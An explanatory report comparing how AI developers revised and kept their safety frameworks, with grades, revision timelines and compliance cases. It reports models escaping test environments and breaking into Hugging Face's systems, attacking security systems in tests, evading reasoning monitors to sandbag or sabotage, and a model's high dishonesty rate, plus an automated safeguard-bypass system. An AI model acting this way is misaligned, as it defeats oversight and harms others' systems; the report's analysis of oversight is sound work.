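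Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 22 September 2025, mostly tightened its rules. It added a critical level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could use to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a similar danger, from its own framework five months earlier. Version 3.0 also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can greatly accelerate AI research. By then, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 models had set off early warnings for cyberattacks and for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

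### Meta and xAI

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, promised to stop development if a model reached critical risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes Meta had described and Meta could not reduce the risk. Even without a competitor clause, the word "uniquely" made this test depend on other developers, because Meta's model would not meet it if a rival's model already gave the same help.

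By mid-2026 Meta's framework gave more detail on how the company identifies risks and included new provisions on losing control of a model. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with these additions but also listed it among the developers that had weakened their promises to pause.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models not yet in development. The final version followed on 20 August, about three months later than promised, and contained the numerical limits on restricted questions and dishonesty. These limits concern how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, so no level of capability automatically triggers stronger protection. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised xAI in 2026 for having no procedure that connects a breach of its thresholds with decisions about release. That is hard to square with the August 2025 text, which made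 the limit on restricted questions a condition of release, unless the reviewers meant that nothing shows how xAI would enforce it.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest outside assessment of these changes. Seven experts, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute published averages but not individual grades.

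| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making them depend on competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and believed it had undermined safety frameworks in general. They urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0. Even so, these four companies received the four highest grades for their frameworks. The grades cover much more than the pause clause, and the lowest-ranked companies had published no framework.

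The policies themselves support the finding most clearly for Anthropic, which removed an explicit promise. OpenAI still had a pause clause in June 2026, though it was looser than the 2023 version, and Google DeepMind's clause had always allowed measures other than a pause.

The index also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing AI development. All of them made this conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that everyone can verify. They did not define what would trigger or end such a pause.

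The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. This is a good reason to treat the grades with caution. The finding about pause clauses is easier to check, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. The index's evidence ends in early June, so it does not cover Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's planned rewrite or the 14-day waiting period.

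### The revisions by date

Several revisions that loosened a policy came shortly before a threshold or standard applied, or when a model was close to it. A company may loosen a rule at that point because the rule is about to become burdensome, or because it discovers the rule's flaws only when it prepares to use it. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right, and some revisions that tightened a policy came at similar moments.

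| Date | Policy | Main changes | Direction | How close models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Less frequent tests, fewer numbers, broader competitor clause; new AI research threshold and reports | Mostly looser | No threshold reached |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Competitor clause; security levels and a section on deception | Mixed | No critical level reached |
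| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New thresholds; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Mixed | ASL-3 expected soon |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Persuasion removed, competitor clause added, pause clause loosened; AI self-improvement and internal misalignment added | Mixed | One level below High for persuasion, near High for biology |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Looser | Eight days before first use |
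| August 2025 | xAI, final version | Draft for future models replaced by a policy with numerical limits | Tighter | No capability level to reach |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Manipulation and more internal use covered | Tighter | Early warnings in two areas |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Unconditional pause clause removed, state-level security made a recommendation; Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Looser on development, tighter on disclosure | AI R&D-4 hard to rule out |
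| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | AI research threshold defined by the overall rate of progress | Clarified, partly looser | New threshold not reached |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Trust can request outside reviews and approve reviewers | Tighter | Not tied to a threshold |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Unclear | Not clear |
| By June 2026 | Meta, fuller framework | More on identifying risks and loss of control; weaker promise to pause, according to the index | Mixed | Not clear |
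| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | AI research threshold narrowed, fewer staff see full reports; redactions disclosed | Mostly looser | Four months before Anthropic said it had met the threshold |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, rewrite announced | New text not yet published | Unknown | Critical level in cybersecurity not ruled out |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, outside its main policy | 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones | Tighter | AI research threshold met, on expected progress |

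## Is weakening a policy before it binds a broken promise?

Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause clause in February 2026, before any of its models had triggered it, so the company never violated the clause. Many people who had followed the policy closely still called the change a broken promise, while the people who wrote the new version called it an overdue correction.

### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

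In the first version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected its main commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to the Odyssey, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

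Mowshowitz also quotes an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the document. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger explained that this reply was about what the conditions were, and was not a claim that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, considers the exchange a poor example but concedes that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. Thomas calls this poor judgement and admits to sharing in it.

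The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment, but says it was meant to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has told critics that he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what and who relied on it.

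Mowshowitz's main argument, which doesn't depend on those accounts, is that no court enforces a voluntary promise, so the only penalty for breaking one is other people's anger. If a company can withdraw a promise once it becomes burdensome, and nobody objects, the promise doesn't constrain the company. He therefore wants Anthropic to call its new promises "intentions".

Mowshowitz and Habryka both think a company can be right to abandon a promise and still deserve to lose some trust for having made it, much as a firm that pulls out of an unwise contract still owes damages. Neither thinks Anthropic should have kept the clause just because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable given Anthropic's aims, and Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting this early.

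### The case that the revision was legitimate

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists three goals they had at the time: to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the dangers. A voluntary pause was not a core goal. METR's original proposal even suggested an escape clause for developers whose rivals rushed ahead. Such a developer could continue if it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger and told its employees, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

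On this view, a pause by one company might not reduce the total risk. Karnofsky believes some competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and that a company proposing a general slowdown has more influence if it is a leading developer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same argument in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

Karnofsky also argues that the evidence of danger was much less clear than the policy's designers had expected. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to create weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". A company that paused at the start of it would be asking governments to act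 on evidence it did not have, and he fears they would see the pause as a false alarm.

### Pressure on capability findings

People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once a model could help state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much.

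Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed these thresholds. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He says he felt this pressure, but doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He has an interest in defending the rewrite, but his admission is fairly credible because it hardly helps Anthropic to admit that its safety findings were made under pressure.

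The auditors in Gujarat faced a similar problem, since an honest reading could cost their client a great deal. The experiment there left the pollution limits alone and changed who chose and paid the auditors. Anthropic instead left the decision with its own executives and removed most of the consequences. This probably makes an honest finding easier, but it also means the finding has less effect. Some pressure remains, because under the new policy a "highly capable" model can still trigger a delay or a compulsory outside review.

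### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first reacted negatively to the rewrite but then became more positive. They describe three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the clause and paused when necessary, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do useful safety research. It could have kept the clause and later used the clause's exception for competitors, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the clause openly and offer something else in return.

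Williams and Freund worry less than other critics about losing the clause, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If they are right, the rewrite changed the company's likely behaviour less than the headlines suggested, but the clause was also unreliable well before Anthropic removed it. That would support the critics' view that the company had oversold it.

Even an unreliable clause had some value. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and that releasing a model in defiance of the clause would have drawn far more attention than a report that admits to high risk. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new disclosures. They think Anthropic could have added unconditional promises that were easy to keep, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing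 models above a certain capability level.

### What the escape clauses allowed

Anthropic's defenders say that the promise to pause was always conditional. This is much truer of the second version than of the first.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A clearly bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world |
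| Conditions | Consult governments and explain the decision publicly as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk, including Anthropic's share, and press the US government to regulate |
| Are rivals' dangerous models an excuse? | No, according to a footnote on how to set safety levels | Yes, if Anthropic adds little to the risk |

Anthropic explained in the 2023 footnote that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", so the dangers of other companies' models would not make similar dangers acceptable in its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also put the broader exception in a footnote, while the opening summary still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Someone who joined the company in early 2024 because of its policy had therefore relied on a version with a much narrower exception. Williams and Freund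 conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

In 2026 Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy rather than the escape clause. By its own account, the situation the clause described had not arisen, and amending the policy let it loosen the rules without declaring that AI had become dangerous. Karnofsky gives two main reasons for not waiting to invoke the clause: staff would have had to work with two incompatible plans, and he expected that invoking it would alarm nobody and teach other developers that they could scrap commitments without consequence. These reasons are sensible, but the conditions in an escape clause don't restrain a company that can always amend its policy instead.

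The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed amendments, and the company wrote that it expected most of them to be incremental. But it describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic complied with the wording of its policy but gave up what many readers had reasonably taken to be its central promise.

### How Anthropic made the change

Outsiders got almost no notice. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to publish any changes before they took effect. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on the day Anthropic announced it, and expressly allows this. Inside the company, the debate lasted about a year. According to Thomas, many employees could follow early discussions from January 2025 and saw near-final drafts for at least three months. Karnofsky cites this long process as evidence that Anthropic can't simply revise its policy whenever it likes.

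The company explained its reasons at length and admitted that parts of the original plan had failed. It had been less open about a smaller change the year before, when it dropped its promise to define the next safety level in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the main version history did not mention the removal, although a linked document did.

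The policy requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no outsider had to agree. Anthropic replaced the old promises with Risk Reports and a Roadmap of goals. Karnofsky considers the Roadmap incompatible with the old policy, because staff need to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low. He sees less conflict with the Risk Reports, though he thinks the old thresholds would have distorted them. Anthropic could therefore have introduced the reports without dropping the pause clause.

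### When changing a promise serves its purpose

No promise can cover everything that might happen. Suppose the paint maker that promised to remove lead by 2025 learns in 2024 that the only available substitute causes cancer. Keeping the promise would now harm the people it was meant to protect. If the company had made the promise in a contract with a hospital, the two could agree on new terms, and the hospital could refuse if the company only wanted to save money, but nobody has the power to refuse when a company changes a promise it made to the public.

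A company is most likely to notice the flaws in a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Suppose 100 promises have become expensive, and 30 of them no longer serve their purpose. Companies that decide alone might drop all 30, along with half of the 70 that still serve their purpose, so only about 46% of the changes would be justified. An independent body that is wrong in one case out of ten would release companies from 27 of the 30 obsolete promises and 7 of the 70 useful ones. About 79% of those changes would be justified, though companies would still be held to three obsolete promises.

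Some of Anthropic's reasons fit the example of the paint maker better than others. The grey zone seems to be a real discovery, since METR and Anthropic had both expected clearer test results. But METR's proposal and the first version of Anthropic's policy had already dealt with the problem of reckless competitors in 2023, and Karnofsky writes that the lack of regulation was not a recent realisation either.

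Anthropic also argues that one company can't meet the highest security requirements alone, and cites a report in which the research institute RAND calls its top security level, SL5, "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the standard that Anthropic turned into a recommendation was SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky's estimate that Anthropic could not stop state-backed hackers in time is more relevant, but it comes from inside the company.

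The old requirement would probably have applied soon. Anthropic has since stated in its securities filing that it meets the new threshold for AI-accelerated research. The old threshold for dramatic acceleration used a similar measure and also counted projected progress.

### Rules that could limit revision

A notice period is the simplest limit. If Anthropic had to publish any loosening 90 days in advance, the old pause clause would have stayed in force until late May 2026, and critics could have objected while the company could still change its mind. A determined company could wait out the notice period, but it would have to plan ahead, and it couldn't loosen a standard eight days before first applying it, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

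A stronger rule would require the consent of someone who doesn't profit from the change. Anthropic could, for instance, give its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over any loosening, instead of only consulting it. Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust, given its composition, deserves much confidence. An outside organisation would be more independent, but suitable ones are hard to find. Karnofsky says that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and might become major donors to the nonprofits that could review the company's work. He also worries that a company has little recourse against an unreasonable reviewer, because it can't argue in public about confidential details.

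A third possibility is to forbid companies from loosening a policy once a model is close to a threshold. This targets the most suspicious revisions, but someone has to decide what counts as close. If the company decides, the pressure Karnofsky describes will affect that decision instead. The rule would also encourage companies to loosen their policies early. In February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but the thresholds that might have forced a pause were further off. A narrow version of the rule might therefore not have protected the pause clause.

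Requiring outside consent best addresses the basic problem that the company judges its own excuse for weakening a policy. It would also allow a correction close to a threshold if the flaw is real. Until suitable outsiders exist, a notice period is easy to adopt and would at least prevent surprises. Neither rule should delay changes that only make a policy stricter.

### How to score a revision

A forecaster using a company's record has to decide how to count promises that the company loosened before they were tested. Suppose a company has made ten promises. When tested, it kept four and broke one. It loosened three others before any test, and the remaining two have not been tested yet.

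| Treatment of the three loosened promises | Kept | Missed | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| As missing data | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Left out |
| As breaches | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | Counted as missed |
| As an outcome of their own | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Treating promises that were loosened before they took effect as missing data is fair only if the company's reasons for loosening them had nothing to do with whether it would have kept them. That is seldom plausible. Companies probably loosen the promises they were more likely to break, as with the emissions targets that disappeared from company reports.

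Counting every loosened promise as a breach makes the opposite mistake. It treats a company that announces and explains a change like one that secretly ignores its own rules, even though a regulator can respond to an announcement but not to a hidden violation. It would also penalise the paint maker for refusing to use a carcinogen.

It is therefore better to score loosening as a separate outcome, and to record how close the promise was to being tested and whether anyone outside the company agreed to the change. People can then combine the figures to suit their purpose. A neighbour who depends on the original protection should add the loosened promises to the missed ones, because the protection is gone in both cases. Someone who wants to know whether the company obeys its current published rules should look only at the tested promises.

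Anthropic's pause clause belongs in the third column because the company loosened it without outside consent before it was tested, and probably not long before it would have applied. In predicting whether Anthropic will make a large sacrifice for safety, this should count more like noncompliance than like missing data. Hubinger once predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would ever force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on this, which traded at about 0% by April 2026, although Anthropic had not violated the clause.

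To avoid this trap, a forecaster can split the question in two:

P(kept as written) = P(wording survives until the test) × P(company passes, if it does)

In the example, the wording survived in five of eight cases and the company passed four of those five tests, so the answer is 62.5% × 80% = 50%. A forecaster who looks only at the tests would say 80%.

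## Have AI developers done what their policies said while they were in force?

Only one systematic study has looked at whether AI developers kept their safety commitments, and it covers the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, not their own safety policies. The rest of the evidence comes from single cases, and in several of them the company and its critics disagree about what the commitment required.

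### The White House study

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments. These range from testing models for dangerous abilities to supporting research on society's greatest challenges. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

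The average score was about 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 4 (13%). Versions of the paper report averages from 52% to 54%, but the company scores they list average 52.5%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. The September group's listed scores average 42.9%, so a few points may have changed between drafts, but the gap is about 25 percentage points either way. The gap resembles the one between early and late joiners among the electric utilities. The July group's extra time can't explain much of it, since both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring.

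The July group, however, included most of the largest AI developers. Six of its seven members belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, and all six scored at least 66%. The seventh, Inflection, a smaller company outside the forum, scored 36.7%, the same as four September signatories. One company is limited evidence, but its score suggests that the kind of company mattered more than the date on which it signed. Some of the commitments were also a poor fit for the September group, because they concerned protecting advanced models, which several of those companies hardly develop.

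Many of the points required no effort. Four of the 30 indicators concern labelling AI-generated audio and images, and companies that made no such models received all four points automatically, although nothing had tested those commitments. Without these indicators, a company with 11 points that included these four would drop from 37% to 27% (7 of 26). Every company also earned a point for reporting what its models can do, which is ordinary marketing.

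Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but that doesn't fit the other figures. Three companies scored two points out of three and the remaining two scored lower, so the average can't exceed 17%.

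A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which is different from finding a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to withhold information about their security. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each security indicator publicly, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

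The scores may also be too generous. The researchers relied on the companies' own accounts and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company could earn points for things it would have done anyway. The 52% is best read as a measure of the compliance an outsider could see.

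Even that was hard to measure. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about a quarter, largely because vague wording made it unclear what the commitments required of each company. If two researchers with the same documents and rubric disagree that often, a company can easily defend its own reading of a commitment.

### The Seoul deadline and late safety reports

The promise made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check, because signatories had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Nine of the 16 original signatories had published a full one by then: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Several of these frameworks appeared in the ten days before the deadline. xAI published only a draft, which Gallagher says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* was largely placeholders.

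The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were still missing from METR's list of published policies in December 2025. METR decides what belongs on its list, so some of them may regard other documents as sufficient. Even on a generous count, more than a third of the original signatories missed a deadline that required little more than writing a document.

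The White House commitments also required companies to publish a safety report on each significant new model that was more powerful than the existing frontier. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally, but the public could already use the model, and the commitment made no exception for experiments. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying that it was not a frontier model. That is a reasonable reading of the commitment, since it covers only models beyond the existing frontier.

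xAI, which had not signed the White House commitments, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report on it about six weeks later. Its adviser Dan Hendrycks said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had to take this on trust in the meantime.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Ten months later the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

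Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups. It did not publish how much computing power the work had received.

Although the promise included a number, it did not say how much compute the team would get each year, so OpenAI could have postponed nearly all of it until 2027 without breaking the wording. The 20% also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a share of its total that shrank as it bought more chips. On the available evidence, OpenAI dropped the promise, and it was probably well behind when it did.

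### Anthropic's list of its own shortfalls

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's early compliance comes from Anthropic. When it replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, after 13 months, the company listed four ways it had fallen short of the text. One was the round of tests that finished three days late. Anthropic had also replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy, though a strict reading might have required an amendment.

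The other two shortfalls affected what the tests could show. Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason in writing before it answers or taking the best of several attempts, which may make a model look less capable than it is. In one area, the tests were also not designed to provide the sixfold safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four problems on its list had posed minimal risk. This is plausible for a delay of three days but less obvious for tests that might underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic responded to three of the four at least partly by changing the policy. It deserves some credit for publishing the list, since nobody outside the company could have found most of these problems. However, a developer that publishes no such list will appear to have a better record.

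Anthropic also kept a more demanding commitment in May 2025 by having the ASL-3 protections ready for Claude Opus 4, although it had just loosened the security standard.

### Three releases that critics challenged

The best-documented complaints come from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' AI safety policies and campaigns for stricter rules. Gallagher's article describes three of these complaints and the companies' replies.

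xAI's case is the simplest. Its policy of 20 August 2025 did not allow it to release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to say things they don't believe. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for programming. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater for a model that carries out tasks on its own. A programmer also has to be able to believe a model that reports that its code works. An exception for coding models might still be sensible, but xAI would have had to write it into the policy, and it had been free to do so only a week before. The company later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49%, just inside the limit.

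Whether OpenAI complied with its safety framework depends on how one reads a table in it. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics said that classification required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found no ambiguity in the wording.

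The framework's text mostly supports the critics. For large-scale internal use of a model at this level, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", with no mention of autonomy. Autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the danger, and OpenAI seems to have treated that description as a condition. This reading would also make the safeguards depend on a finding that OpenAI could not reliably make, because the company said it had no robust way to measure this kind of autonomy. OpenAI probably failed to meet the requirement, although the framework was only ten months old and the company had written it alone.

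Google's case is less clear. On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", which seems to describe this update.

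A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done more safety evaluations and found the update safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, the first answer was misleading. But the clause Gallagher quotes requires Google to evaluate an update, not to publish the results, so Google may have kept its promise without outsiders being able to confirm it.

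### OpenAI's pause over Astra

The most demanding test of compliance so far came in August 2026, after a security failure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that OpenAI's models had escaped from their test environments at least three times in the preceding weeks. In one case, models working on a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that these models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra, the company's next flagship, was not among them.

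On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new tests that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day. For a Critical model, OpenAI's framework required a halt until the company had specified suitable safeguards, and it also required adequate protection during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing its work on Astra as the framework required.

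OpenAI's announcements describe several different pauses, and they give different reasons for them.

| What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach |
| Some training of its latest models, including Astra, for two weeks | Mainly the breach |
| Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Possible Critical capability |
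| Its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Higher safety and security standards for training, after both events |

The two-week pause, which attracted the most attention, seems to have been prompted more by the breach than by the framework. On 18 August OpenAI named both events as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it described the pause more narrowly, saying that it was a response to the Hugging Face incident and gave the company time to secure its training systems. A company whose models had just broken into another firm would probably have stopped some training even without a published framework. The restrictions on Astra are better evidence that the framework made a difference, because Astra had no part in the breach.

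Under those restrictions, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet the stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the model's weights. Whether it should have stopped everything depends on when it finished specifying the Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities, so it had to settle the standard while such a model was already in development. By 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements and begun to apply them, but it did not say when it considered the Critical standard complete, so outsiders can't tell whether all work on Astra should have stopped for some days in August.

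In another respect, OpenAI did more than the clause required. The clause applies to a model that reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it. OpenAI had begun restricting the work more than three weeks earlier, when it could not rule out that Astra was at that level.

OpenAI reported great expense and delays to its research, sacrifices of a kind that most developers' promises had never required. It estimated that its new monitoring added computing costs equal to about 20% of those of the work being monitored. On 18 August, a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first.

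OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it. Its framework allowed the release if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and the company judged that they did. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the breach. The test gave a model a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the runs that imitated the original hacking test, and Astra never did. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

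OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. These monitors are one of OpenAI's main safeguards. The company stressed that Astra behaved this way mainly when told to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests.

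As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI kept its promise on Astra at considerable sacrifice. The case is weaker evidence of what it would do if a dangerous model appeared without a public security failure forcing it to act, or if the safeguards took a year to build instead of a month.

### Anthropic's Roadmap goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has a longer list of results, though for smaller, non-binding promises. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording and dates of the goals the company has completed, changed or retired since February 2026, which makes the record unusually easy to follow.

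| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March |
| Set a follow-up goal on data or announce that there will be none | 11 May 2026 | Announced on 5 May that there would be none |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as complete on 2 April |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then broadly completed |
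| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Systematic checks that Claude is trained to follow its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| In-house method of finding ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

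Anthropic clearly met four of these eight goals on time. The entries don't show exactly when it finished two more, so it may have met them on time or missed them by a few days. It postponed the research environment ten days before the deadline to move staff and resources to more general security improvements, so the original goal counts as revised. It did little of the planned work on physical security, even in the final version.

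The goal on Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, counts as partly missed because Anthropic retired the goal after the target date. The company had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely reviewing samples of its training data, because the reviews found nothing that other checks had not already caught. Stopping the reviews may be a sensible use of resources, but an observer can't verify that.

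The last goal in the table was the most demanding. Anthropic built an automated system to get past its protections against biological weapons and compared it with the outsiders who earn rewards for doing the same. The system had to get answers to eight forbidden questions despite those protections, and it was tested on three generations of them. It beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the human attempts took weeks or months.

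This is a fairly good record of doing planned work, but none of the goals required Anthropic to delay a model. The record is therefore weak evidence about whether the company would give up something as valuable as a release.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

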